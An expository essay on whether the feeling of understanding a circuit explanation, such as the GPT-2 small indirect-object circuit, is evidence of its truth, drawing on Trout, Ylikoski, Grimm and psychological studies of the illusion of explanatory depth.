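# When a circuit explanation feels right: how far the sense of understanding can be trusted in mechanistic interpretability

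## Circuit explanations and the feeling of understanding them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts and how they work together. It is needed because nobody writes down the steps by which a network turns an input into an output. Developers write a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network performs well. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call an analysis mechanistic only if it deals with the network's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on them, rather than just showing that an internal value correlates with a behaviour.

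A circuit explanation usually describes in words and diagrams how parts of a model produce an answer. For example, one part might detect a repeated word and pass a signal to another part, which leads to the answer. Such explanations can be very satisfying to read, but whether that satisfaction is evidence that they are true is a separate question. A full example makes that question easier to discuss.

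### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network then adds to this list, and the running total at each token's position is called the residual stream. Layers contain attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head compares a "query" computed there with "keys" computed at that position and earlier ones, reads mostly from the positions that match best, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. MLPs transform the contents of each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability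 the model assigns to it as the next token. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, for a total of 144.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on a given input. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. Researchers turned from single neurons to directions because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that single attention heads have the same problem. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out one identifiable computation.

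Researchers intervene on a component to find out what it contributes. In ablation, they remove the component or replace its output, then see what changes. The crudest method is to set the output to zero, which can mislead because later components may rely on its usual average value. Mean ablation substitutes that average. In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one run of the network into another. If copying a head's output from a run on a different sentence changes the answer, the head carries something that the answer depends on. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation, or a circuit running with everything else ablated, matches what the full network computes.

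### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used these tools on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated over 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. These figures compare only the two names. The average probability of the right name was 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% from its own run of the task.

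A simple procedure gives the answer by listing the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that GPT-2 small follows this procedure, using 26 attention heads in seven groups.

| Group of heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
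| Duplicate Token Heads | attend from the second "John" to the first and write down its position |
| Induction Heads | detect the same repetition by way of the token after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition Heads | carry the repetition signal to the end of the sentence and turn the Name Mover Heads away from "John" |
| Name Mover Heads | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
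| Backup Name Mover Heads | copy the name if an experimenter disables the Name Mover Heads |

The team worked backwards from the output. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces a head's signal only along chosen routes, to insert values from sentences with three unrelated names, and looked for a fall in the logit difference. Three late heads stood out. Their attention to the indirect object averaged 0.59. When the team simulated perfect attention to a name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head, so they called these heads "Name Movers". The team then looked for what steers the Name Movers and found four S-Inhibition Heads. Patching these shifted the Name Movers' attention back towards "John". Further experiments separated two signals in the S-Inhibition Heads' output, one for which name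 to avoid and one for which position to avoid, and found that the position signal had the larger effect.

A circuit narrative is a verbal story of this kind, which gives each part a role and describes how the parts produce the behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging theirs, rather than relying on how well it read. *F*(*M*) is the average logit difference of the full model, and *F*(*C*) is that of the circuit alone.

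Faithfulness requires |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| to be small. It was 0.46, or 13% of the model's logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit on its own reached 87% of the model's performance. But if a network ran two identical circuits side by side, either one would pass this test, and an explanation that mentioned only one would leave out half the mechanism. Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. It requires that removing any set of heads *K* from both the circuit and the model leave them performing alike, so |*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)| should be small. The discrepancy was small when the team removed random sets or whole groups, but it rose as high as 3.09, compared with the original logit difference of 3.56, when they searched for the worst set. Minimality requires that every head in the circuit make a difference once some set of other heads is removed. All 26 heads passed, though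 some made a difference of as little as 1% of the original logit difference.

By the paper's own account, the circuit fails the hardest tests. A cut-down version without the Backup and Negative heads was about as faithful as the full circuit and did about as badly under the deliberate search. The team also did not intervene on the MLPs, could not explain why the S-Inhibition Heads attend where they do, and skipped some checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads for lack of time.

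It was still an early landmark and, as far as its authors knew, the most detailed attempt until then to reverse-engineer a whole behaviour of a language model. Circuit work has since grown in scale and become partly automatic. Barez and colleagues describe programs that search for circuits. They also describe sparse autoencoders, which break activations into very large numbers of features and by mid-2024 worked on models with billions of parameters. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) examines the original task in six models, including LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether a circuit found on one sentence pattern also works on others, and the results are uneven. In one comparison, a circuit scored 0.87 on its own pattern and 0.54 on a pattern that differs only in the order of the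 first two names. Most search methods still explain how a model produces a single token, and behaviour that unfolds over a long answer remains hard to analyse.

### A true explanation, an ability and a feeling

Someone who has followed the circuit explanation of the Mary and John example may well feel that they now understand how GPT-2 small performs the task. Introspection can confirm that they have this feeling, but not that the explanation is true of the network, or that they could use it to work out what the network would do if things were different.

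The philosopher Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, argues that understanding is an ability, not an experience. People who understand something know what depends on what, so they can draw correct conclusions about cases they have not seen. They can show their understanding by controlling, predicting or explaining the thing. Ylikoski takes from James Woodward the idea that an explanation answers a question of the form "what if things had been different?" The more such questions people can answer, and the more varied the questions, the better they understand. The sense of understanding is the feeling that usually goes with this ability. Ylikoski calls it a fallible indicator because the feeling and the ability can each occur without the other.

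Others also separate the feeling of understanding from understanding itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) traces the distinction to Carl Hempel, who objected that an answer can resolve someone's perplexity and still be scientifically worthless, and to Henk de Regt, who holds that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Philosophers disagree about whether the ability involved in understanding is special. Kareem Khalifa and Emily Sullivan hold that it is not, since ordinary knowledge involves abilities too, but this dispute doesn't affect the distinction between the ability and the feeling. Interpretability researchers define understanding in much the same way. For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs,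 or to achieve other practical goals. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, value the field for the same reason and give an example. The image model CLIP classifies an apple with a paper label reading "phone" as a phone. Researchers could easily explain and predict this behaviour once they had found neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words.

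Consider a sentence in which both names occur twice: John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day, John gives a bottle of milk to someone. If the network drops every repeated name, as the circuit narrative says, no name is left, and a reader should expect the network to fail or at best perform at chance. When Wang and colleagues tested such sentences, the network preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. In a control with an extra "John" instead of the extra "Mary", it did so only 0.4% of the time. The reader would therefore be right to expect more errors but would overestimate how many, since the network still preferred the correct name in about three cases out of four. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) reports a rate of roughly 89% correct for its own sentences.

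They also ran the 26-head circuit by itself on these sentences, and it did better than the full network. Its logit difference was 1.285 times the network's when "Mary" occurred twice and 2.586 times when "Mary" occurred three times. Isolating the circuit means ablating every path outside it, which left the second "John" as the only name with a route into the heads that detect repetition, so those heads could flag nothing else. In the full network, one of the S-Inhibition Heads splits its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary". So for the same sentence, the narrative predicts failure, the isolated circuit outputs "Mary" almost every time, and the full network usually outputs "Mary". The list of components held up better than the narrative about them, because when Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered sentences, they found all the original heads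 again, with some added connections.

A harder test is whether the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) checked how often the circuit outputs the same name as GPT-2 small, counting the model's right and wrong answers separately. Under mean ablation, the circuit matched 99.5% of the right answers and 15.2% of the wrong ones. The second figure was 40.6% under a different ablation method, which shows how much such scores depend on experimental choices. If the model wrote "John" by mistake and the circuit would have written "Mary", the circuit doesn't explain the error, and this is the case for most of the model's errors. Adding 63 head-and-position pairs (each an attention head restored at one place in the sentence) raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new data, and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41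 percentage points. Some of the missing influence came from the object being given, though the explanation based on repeated names gives readers no reason to suspect that the object matters. When the added heads received the information they would have read if the gift had been a snack, the circuit returned to the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

Judging by these tests, the enlarged circuit is also closer to the truth, but few people who read through it will feel that they understand it. It adds dozens of head-and-position pairs to the original, and the role of most of them can't be described in one line.

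Someone can also know a largely true explanation without being able to use it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, fluently describes the circuit, including name movers, S-inhibition heads and head numbers, but credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. A student could memorise the same paragraph for an exam, and reciting it would be no evidence either way about whether the student could apply it to the sentence with two Marys. Ylikoski describes a subtler version of the problem, in which scientists who have worked hard to master a theory mistake their understanding of the theory for an understanding of what it describes. In the same way, someone could know the circuit explanation perfectly and draw only correct inferences from it, yet still be wrong about GPT-2 small.

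The ability can also exist without the feeling of understanding. An engineer who has typed thousands of such sentences into the model might be good at predicting which ones will trip it up, yet never have heard of a Name Mover Head or claim to understand anything. Wang and colleagues concede that their trick sentences "could have been found without our circuit with enough effort". On Ylikoski's account, the engineer has some tacit understanding, though science also requires the principles to be stated. Under Sharkey and colleagues' definition, the skill would not count because it doesn't use knowledge about mechanisms. Neither account requires the feeling.

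In practice, researchers cannot compare a circuit explanation with the truth directly, so they rely on tests, which take time and can mislead, and on their sense that the explanation is right. Barez and colleagues say that people in the field often validate methods by intuitive plausibility instead of rigorous testing. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 review, lists telling accurate explanations from "artifacts of human-imposed narratives" among the field's key challenges. Ylikoski, following the psychologist Frank Keil, describes the feeling of understanding as a signal to stop looking, and nobody could finish a piece of research without some such signal. How much the feeling should count as evidence that an explanation is true depends on how much more often it comes with true explanations than with false ones. If it comes about equally often with both, it is no evidence, however strong it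 is. The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that it is a poor sign of truth.

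## Trout's argument that feeling one understands is no sign of truth

Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that scientists and laypeople recognise a good explanation by the same informal cue: it "feels right". The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce compared accepting an explanation to turning a key in a lock. Trout replies that alchemists surely felt the key turn too. Some psychologists had even defined an explanation as an account that leads to a sense of understanding in the person who hears it.

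Trout's argument has four steps:

1. People accept explanations largely because the explanations give them a sense of understanding.
2. Once people have that sense, they stop looking for other explanations.
3. The sense comes largely from overconfidence and from hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once one knows it. Both can operate whether or not the explanation is true.
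4. The sense is therefore a valid cue only where an accurate theory already stands behind the explanation.

Trout describes the sense of understanding as "just a kind of confidence, abetted by hindsight". If so, it should have the same faults that psychologists have found in people's confidence generally. Most of his evidence supports this third step.

### Accepting an explanation and stopping there

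Trout supports the claim that the feeling drives acceptance mostly with quotations from scientists. James Watson thought the structure of DNA so pretty that it "just had to exist". Darwin found natural selection's explanation of the origin of species "so satisfactory". Copernicus wrote that "the mind shudders" at two alternatives to placing the sun at the centre. These quotations show that the scientists felt strongly about their explanations, but not that they accepted them because of the feeling rather than the evidence behind it.

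Another of Trout's quotations, from the physicist Jean Perrin, fits Trout's argument poorly. Perrin wrote of his wonder that very different methods gave the same value for a molecular magnitude. Trout presents this as a psychological remark, but in the same passage Perrin justifies his confidence by pointing out that the methods agreed even though he had varied the conditions as much as possible. Someone who felt no wonder could still accept Perrin's argument. Trout also says that scientists usually defer to experts or textbooks on matters outside their specialism, and in those cases they may have no sense of having grasped anything. So the first step of Trout's argument is more plausible for researchers judging explanations in their own field than for science as a whole.

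Trout is tentative about the second step, writing that the settled feeling "may be" what prompts people to stop looking for causes. His best illustration is Ptolemy, who took it as established that the earth occupied the middle of the universe and that all heavy things moved towards the earth, and so thought it "idle to seek for causes" of that motion. Trout also borrows William James's phrase for indecision, a "feeling of inward unrest". Any unified and consistent story, true or false, can relieve that unrest.

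Ylikoski also calls the feeling a signal to stop, but thinks it helps people too, because the pleasure of satisfying their curiosity motivates them to learn. A stopping signal does harm only when it comes too early, and whether it usually comes too early depends on what produces it.

### The hindsight and overconfidence experiments

Trout's main evidence on hindsight is a study by Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth (1975). Before President Nixon's trip to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as Nixon meeting Mao or the Americans and Soviets setting up a joint space programme. Between two weeks and six months after the trip, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. Those who could not remember gave the probability they thought they would have given just before the trip. Participants also said which events they thought had happened.

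People remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower probabilities to events they believed had not. After three to six months, 84 percent of them showed this bias, though that figure doesn't measure how far their memories had shifted.

According to Trout, a scientist explaining an extinction or an explosion already knows how it ended, as Fischhoff and Beyth's participants did. Many stories could connect the earlier events to the outcome, but once someone has settled on one, the outcome looks inevitable. He takes an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, in which investigators read the cockpit transcripts after a plane crash and find a tired crew, bad weather and a misunderstanding. Each may have contributed to the crash, but all are common on other flights, so nobody could have used them to predict it.

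The example also shows a gap in the argument. People can overestimate how predictable a crash was and still be right about its causes. The Nixon study measured how well people remembered the probabilities they had estimated, and they didn't have to explain anything.

Trout suggests playing a trick on a colleague. You say that, according to John Darley and Bibb Latané, people are more likely to help someone in need when more bystanders are present. Once the colleague has explained why this is obvious, you reveal that the psychologists found the opposite. Trout reports no trials of this trick, but the reasoning behind it is good. If a person would have found an explanation of either result equally satisfying, the satisfaction is no evidence about which result, or which explanation, is correct.

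As evidence of overconfidence, Trout cites Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1977), who asked people about the most common causes of death in the United States and had them give the odds that their answers were right.

| Odds people gave of being right | Accuracy those odds imply | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% |
| between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1 | at least 99.99% | between 85% and 90% |

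People who gave odds of 100 to 1 should have been wrong about once in a hundred answers, but they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Trout adds that this overconfidence persists across tasks and settings. He also cites Max Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) for the claim that physicists, economists and demographers are overconfident even within their own disciplines.

But the same figures count against Trout's strongest claim. He writes that the sense of understanding should at least be positively correlated with accuracy if it is to be a reason to believe an explanation, and he denies that it is. In this study, accuracy rose with confidence. At stated odds of 100 to 1, the real odds of a right answer were about 2.7 to 1. At stated odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were between 5.7 and 9 to 1. So when stated odds rose at least a hundredfold, real odds only doubled or tripled. People's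 confidence was badly calibrated, meaning that it did not match how often they were right, but it still carried some information.

Ylikoski raises two other objections. The first is that Trout cites no studies of how people judge explanations. His evidence concerns knowledge of facts, such as which causes of death are common, and he extends it to explanations by saying there is no reason to think that answers to why-questions are different. The second is that psychologists dispute whether people have a general bias towards overconfidence. Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson (2000) criticised the idea on theoretical and methodological grounds, and Ylikoski thinks Trout's argument is seriously weakened if they are right. He still thinks the sense of understanding is open to doubt, however. Experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overrate how well they could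 explain how something works, do not rest on the disputed assumptions. They might therefore support Trout's conclusion better than the evidence he gave.

Trout's remaining psychological evidence is the "interview effect". Statistical rules that ignore interviews predict applicants' performance better than hiring and admissions officers who have held unstructured interviews. The interviews even make the officers' own predictions worse, because they add irrelevant information that dilutes the useful information. This evidence is closer to the sense of understanding than a quiz about causes of death, since an interviewer may well come away feeling that they understand the applicant. But these studies, too, test predictions rather than explanations.

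Trout also uses interviews to show why people are slow to learn from their overconfidence. Many accept that a statistical rule outperforms their judgment in the long run, yet they make an exception for the applicant in front of them. They also cannot compare their decisions with the ones they would have made without an interview, so they never find out how much the interview worsened them.

Trout reports in a footnote that Hal Arkes and colleagues (1987) eliminated overconfidence by persistently giving people specially prepared feedback. Trout sets the result aside because scientists do not go through any such exercise. That is a fair point, but the result still means that the bias depends on circumstances and that people's confidence can sometimes become accurate.

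### The historical record and Grimm's defence

Trout also draws evidence from the history of science. Ptolemy was sure that the earth stood at the centre of the universe. Galen attributed melancholy to black bile. The alchemist Paracelsus claimed to have a universal medicine that had cured leprosy and cancer. Trout grants that the sense of understanding sometimes accompanies very secure explanations, such as Darwin's and Perrin's, but concludes that people have had more counterfeit than genuine experiences of understanding.

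Trout does not count the false explanations that felt wrong from the start, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since nobody pursued them and most have left no trace. By contrast, historians remember Ptolemy and Galen because their theories lasted for centuries. A list of satisfying mistakes shows that the feeling of understanding can accompany error, but not whether it accompanies truth more often. In Galen's case, Trout quotes no report of the feeling. He infers it, joking that Galen's satisfaction must have balanced his humours.

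The philosopher Stephen Grimm makes a related complaint in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal* (2005). He believes that people have a "grasping faculty", a capacity for seeing what depends on what, and that using it brings the "feels right" experience. He takes Trout to be claiming that this faculty is wrong more often than not. Grimm replies that the mistakes of astrologers and alchemists are little evidence about everybody else, just as the poor sight of people with cataracts is little evidence about human vision. Even Ptolemy was presumably right on countless ordinary occasions, such as when he saw that a fire would not catch because the wood was wet, or that a horse was limping because it had fallen.

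Grimm supports this with two sets of experiments on how people find causes. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues showed young children a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up and plays music only for certain objects. Even two-year-olds quickly worked out which objects set it off. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2003) showed adults the thoughts of three imaginary aliens and asked which alien was reading the others' minds. The adults did well by watching, and much better when they could change an alien's thoughts and see what happened to the others.

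These experiments have a gap like the one in Trout's evidence. They measured whether people found the right cause, but not whether people felt that they understood, or whether the feeling was stronger when they were right. The tasks were also small, with only a few possible causes. Ptolemy's everyday explanations were easy to check, since anyone who blames wet wood can try again with dry wood, but he could not move the earth to see what would change. Grimm's examples are therefore a good reason to trust the feeling in everyday life, but a much weaker reason to trust it about the kind of theory that worried Trout.

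Grimm himself does not call the faculty reliable, because it can go badly wrong even when it isn't defective. One cause is carelessness, as in his example of Lisa, who follows 100 people taking a new cold remedy. They all recover within a week, so she concludes that the remedy worked. She never checks people who took nothing, who would also have recovered within a week.

Another cause is false background beliefs, which Grimm thinks may be more common. He imagines a careful, double-blind trial in which patients recover only if nuns several thousand miles away pray for them. A man who believes in the power of prayer takes the connection seriously, while an atheist feels no inclination to accept it and suspects a flaw in the study. Whichever of them is wrong about God will misjudge what fits with what in many other cases too, however carefully he reasons. Ptolemy, similarly, was so sure that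 the earth stood still that he never seriously considered explanations in which it moved.

Grimm concludes that the faculty is reliable when people have accurate background beliefs, varied data and good intellectual habits. This is close to Trout's fourth step, that the feeling is a valid cue only where there is an accurate theory, but they differ over what follows. Trout wonders whether the feeling contributes anything if it tracks the truth only when one already has a good theory.

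The sense of understanding can be informative when a person's background theory is accurate, just as a thermometer is informative within the range of temperatures where it works. A mechanic with an accurate theory of engines may still have five possible faults to choose from, and the sense that one of them fits the symptoms could point to the right one. But people also need to know whether their background theory is accurate, and they can't learn that from the feeling. Grimm accepts that someone who only seems to understand has essentially the same experience as someone who really does.

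### Accuracy without the feeling, and the dispute with de Regt

Trout draws what he calls an objectivist conclusion, that an explanation is good because of its relation to the world, whatever anyone feels about it. He holds that an accurate explanation whose parts nobody finds transparent is better than an inaccurate one that gives people the feeling of understanding, and that there is "no substitute for simply being (approximately) right". He adds that good explanations can sustain progress towards more accurate theories.

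Trout supports this by describing knowledge that comes without any sense of understanding. People learn about the world by looking at it, though most know nothing about how the eye converts light into nerve signals. In experiments on memory for voices, people spent several days listening to words spoken by different speakers. Later they identified words faster and more accurately when they heard them in the same voices. They had learned the voices without noticing, since they thought they were only learning words. He counts this ability to recognise things as one form of understanding.

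Trout also remarks that the understanding a good explanation conveys "may be a community achievement". He thinks modern science is too specialised for any one person to piece it all together, and that explanatory understanding, except of the simplest events, does not essentially belong to an individual. If so, one scientist's sense of understanding is hardly proof of what the community understands. He leaves open whether this shared understanding must ultimately depend on some expert who sees the relevant part clearly.

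The philosopher Henk de Regt objected to Trout's objectivism. In *Making sense of understanding* (2004), he took Trout to be denouncing understanding as "irrelevant, if not dangerous" to the pursuit of knowledge. He defended a pragmatic conception instead, arguing that understanding matters to knowledge and depends on scientists' skills and on whether a theory is intelligible to them. This view is attractive because understanding always involves someone who understands, as de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009) note in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*. A theory could be perfectly accurate and still be useless to scientists who did not know how to apply it.

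Trout replied in 2005 that de Regt had fundamentally misinterpreted him and had failed to address his distinction between genuine and counterfeit understanding. The abstract of the 2002 paper supports his reply. It describes accuracy as making the feeling a valid cue to "genuine understanding", which presupposes that such understanding exists. Ylikoski also reads Trout as giving up the notion of understanding, and Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, lists him among those who regard understanding as merely a "subjective feeling". Trout had made the misreading easy by saying little about what genuine understanding is. He ended the 2002 paper by declining, for the time being, to set out his own account of explanation.

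Like Trout, de Regt separates the feeling of understanding from understanding itself, so their dispute has less bearing than it first seems on whether the feeling can be trusted. Even if de Regt is right that scientists' skills matter to knowledge, that is no reason to trust the feeling more.

In a later paper, *Scientific understanding: truth or dare?*, he argues that understanding a phenomenon is the ability to use a theory to predict how it will behave, and that the theory has to be intelligible but need not be true. If he is right, and if the sense of understanding reliably shows when someone has this ability, then the feeling would be a good sign that a theory is usable, but scientists would still need some other reason to think it true.

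### Fluency

Trout returned to the subject in a 2007 article, a 2010 talk entitled "Why Fluent Explanations Feel Truth-y", and his book *Wondrous Truths* (2016). The philosopher John Norton described the talk in the University of Pittsburgh's *What's a SOU worth?* (2010), where SOU stands for "sense of understanding". Fluency is the ease with which the mind takes something in. Familiar ideas are fluent, and people easily mistake the comfortable feeling of fluency for a sign of truth. Trout's example was a false rumour about Barack Obama's religion. People told that the rumour is false remember this for a while, but eventually a sizeable share of them remember only the rumour, which feels familiar and so starts to feel true. Familiarity also makes people judge ideas more beautiful.

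This is a better argument than the one from general overconfidence. Hearing a claim ten times from the same source makes it easier to take in but no more likely to be true, so any part of the feeling of understanding that comes from repetition is not evidence of truth. This would hold even if Juslin and his colleagues were right that people are not overconfident in general. Ylikoski's other objection still has some force, because rumours are not explanations.

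Norton added an example from physics. In the 1910s, physicists judged Einstein's general theory of relativity hideously complicated. By the 1970s, the definitive textbook called Newton's theory monstrous compared with Einstein's. Norton suspects that familiarity alone explains the reversal. If so, physicists' sense of beauty changed for a reason unrelated to evidence. They came to prefer the more accurate theory, but familiarity with a worse theory could have led them to prefer that one instead.

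Norton was waiting for Trout to explain how explanation can help science progress if its appeal is so misleading. Trout answered in the closing minutes that scientists largely corrected the errors of earlier theories in the seventeenth century, and that the sense of understanding from explanations within the corrected theories has corresponded to the truth since then. Norton was not satisfied, because he thought Trout's examples of failure, such as Aristotle's belief that the wind determines the sex of offspring, look ridiculous only to people who insist that a good explanation must be true. By other standards, some of these examples might have been perfectly cogent explanations.

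Norton may be right about what makes an explanation good, but this does not help anyone who wants to use the feeling of understanding as a guide to truth. Trout was warning about explanations that were cogent in their time and felt right but were false. A more serious problem with Trout's answer is that it only helps people who work with well-established theories, because researchers in a young field do not yet know whether their theories are good.

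### Worthless, or unreliable without feedback

Trout makes a strong claim and a weak one without clearly separating them. The strong claim is that the sense of understanding is not even positively correlated with accuracy, which would make it worthless as evidence. The weak claim, which is much easier to defend, is that this sense is unreliable "by itself" but that an accurate theory can make it a valid cue.

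The strong claim is true only if the feeling accompanies false explanations about as often as true ones. Nothing Trout cites measures this. The nearest evidence is the study of stated odds, in which people who were more confident were also right more often. Grimm's everyday examples make the strong claim even harder to believe. People constantly feel sure about why a fire went out or a horse limped, and if they were right no more often than when they felt unsure, they would soon notice.

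The weak claim is that the feeling is unreliable when people lack either an accurate theory or regular feedback on their judgements. Interviewers never find out how they would have chosen without the interviews, and they stay overconfident, whereas the people Arkes and his colleagues trained got persistent feedback and stopped being overconfident. This evidence doesn't test the sense of understanding directly, but it fits Grimm's account as well as Trout's.

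Even on the weak claim, the feeling often counts for little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it accompanies 90 percent of true explanations and 60 percent of false ones. If a researcher gives an explanation a 50 percent chance of being true, finding that it feels right should raise that to 60 percent. If the explanation started at 10 percent, the feeling should raise it only to about 14 percent. The feeling is some evidence in both cases, but a researcher who felt certain in either would be making a serious mistake.

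Feedback might make the feeling of understanding more reliable, but nobody knows how far this would work for scientific explanations. In 2009, Ylikoski found no studies of ways to improve how scientists explain things, and research on reading suggests that people do not easily learn to judge how well they have understood a text. He proposes that scientists state more exactly what they are explaining and what they are taking for granted, so that others can check them. Scientists would then get better feedback on their sense of understanding and depend on it less.

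## Psychological studies of how well people judge their own understanding

Trout cited no experiments on explanations, but some appeared in the same year as his paper. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices and then to explain how the devices worked. After trying to explain them, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

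### Rating, explaining and rating again

Ylikoski and a later paper on memory, *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, then rated again how well they had understood them at the start.
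4. They answered questions that experts consider central to understanding the items, and rated their initial understanding again.
5. They read a short expert explanation of each item and rated their initial understanding a last time.

Ylikoski reports that across several studies, ratings dropped strongly when participants rated their understanding again, and that participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees* describes a later experiment with about 160 people. The difference between ratings before and after explaining accounted for 10 percent of the variation left after setting aside the other factors, which is conventionally a medium-sized effect. That figure pools devices with procedures, so the drop for devices alone may have been larger. Participants who had been made to feel powerful lowered their ratings more than those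 who had been made to feel powerless.

Hindsight bias cannot explain these drops, because it would raise the last rating. Someone who has just read an expert's explanation of a zipper should, if anything, tend to think they knew it all along.

General overconfidence cannot easily explain them either. When Rozenblit and Keil asked about facts (national capitals), procedures (how to cook pasta) or narratives (the plots of films), people rated their knowledge quite accurately and were not surprised by what they turned out to know. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) similarly found that second and fourth graders overrated their understanding of devices but not of procedures.

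The contrast with narratives is a problem for readers of circuit research. Someone who can retell a circuit narrative may correctly judge that they know the story, and could easily mistake this for a judgement about how well they understand the network.

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining one phenomenon also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand unrelated ones. The usual explanation for the drop, that people find gaps in their knowledge of zippers when they try to explain one, is therefore incomplete. Explaining anything at all seems to make people more cautious about how well they understand how things work, though it doesn't seem to affect their confidence in their knowledge of capital cities.

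These experiments come closer to Trout's subject than quizzes about causes of death, but they still don't test his claim directly. A person who rates their understanding of zippers at five and then at three may have believed nothing false about zippers. They thought they had a detailed explanation and found that they had only a rough one. The experiments therefore show that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to how much of an explanation someone has. They don't show whether it is also a poor guide to the truth of an explanation that someone has in full.

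### Why people overrate their explanations

Rozenblit and Keil suggested four contributing causes. One is that people confuse what they remember with what they could work out by looking. Someone with a can opener in front of them can see which wheel turns which, and may wrongly think they could explain it from memory.

Another is that people confuse levels of explanation. The satisfaction of knowing that the brakes stop a car leads them to assume that they also know how the brake lines and pads do it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives a reason for this confusion. "How does this work?" can mean either how to use a thing or how its parts produce what it does. Someone who asks this while connecting a phone to a speaker wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio. In two experiments, people rated their understanding of devices lower after being prompted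 to think about mechanisms. They had learned nothing new about the devices, which suggests that many of the higher ratings were answers to the easier question of how to use them.

One of the remaining two causes is that an explanation has no obvious finishing point. A person asked for the capital of Portugal either has a name ready or doesn't, but a person asked how a sewing machine works can't easily tell in advance what a complete answer would contain, so they can't check whether they have one. The other cause is that people rarely give full explanations, so they have little record of past failures to learn from.

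If this last pair matters, people who explain things for a living should do better.

### Whether expertise helps

The best-known evidence suggests that expertise can make people worse at judging their own understanding. Glenberg and Epstein had found that readers' confidence that they understood a text hardly predicted their scores on a test of it. This did not match the two researchers' own experience of reading, and they wondered whether that was because they mostly read in their own field. Their next study, *Inexpert calibration of comprehension* (1987), tested whether experts judge better.

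They recruited 70 students who had taken at least two university courses in physics or in music theory. Each student read 32 one-paragraph texts, half on physics and half on music. For each text, the students rated from 1 to 6 how confident they were that they could judge an inference drawn from the text's central principle. Then they judged one such inference true or false.

Glenberg and Epstein measured the match with a statistic called gamma. Take every pair of texts where a student was more confident about one than the other, and got one right and the other wrong. Then

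γ = *P*(the more confident text was the one they got right) − *P*(it was the one they got wrong).

A gamma of 1 means that students were always more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and a gamma of 0 means that their confidence was no guide to which answers were right. The average was 0.06 within music and 0.02 within physics, and neither differed reliably from zero. When a student felt surer of one physics text than of another, the text they felt surer of was the one they got right about 51 percent of the time.

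Students who had taken more physics courses were worse at judging how well they understood physics texts. Glenberg and Epstein's equations predict a gamma of 0.32 on physics texts for a student with no physics courses and an average number of music courses, but 0.02 for a student with an average number of both. Glenberg and Epstein suggest that students with some training rated physics texts highly because they thought "I am good at physics", without assessing the individual text. To check this, they calculated a confidence rating for each student using only the number of courses taken in the two subjects. Across all 32 texts, these artificial ratings predicted right answers as well as the students' real ones, with an average gamma of 0.22 compared with 0.20.

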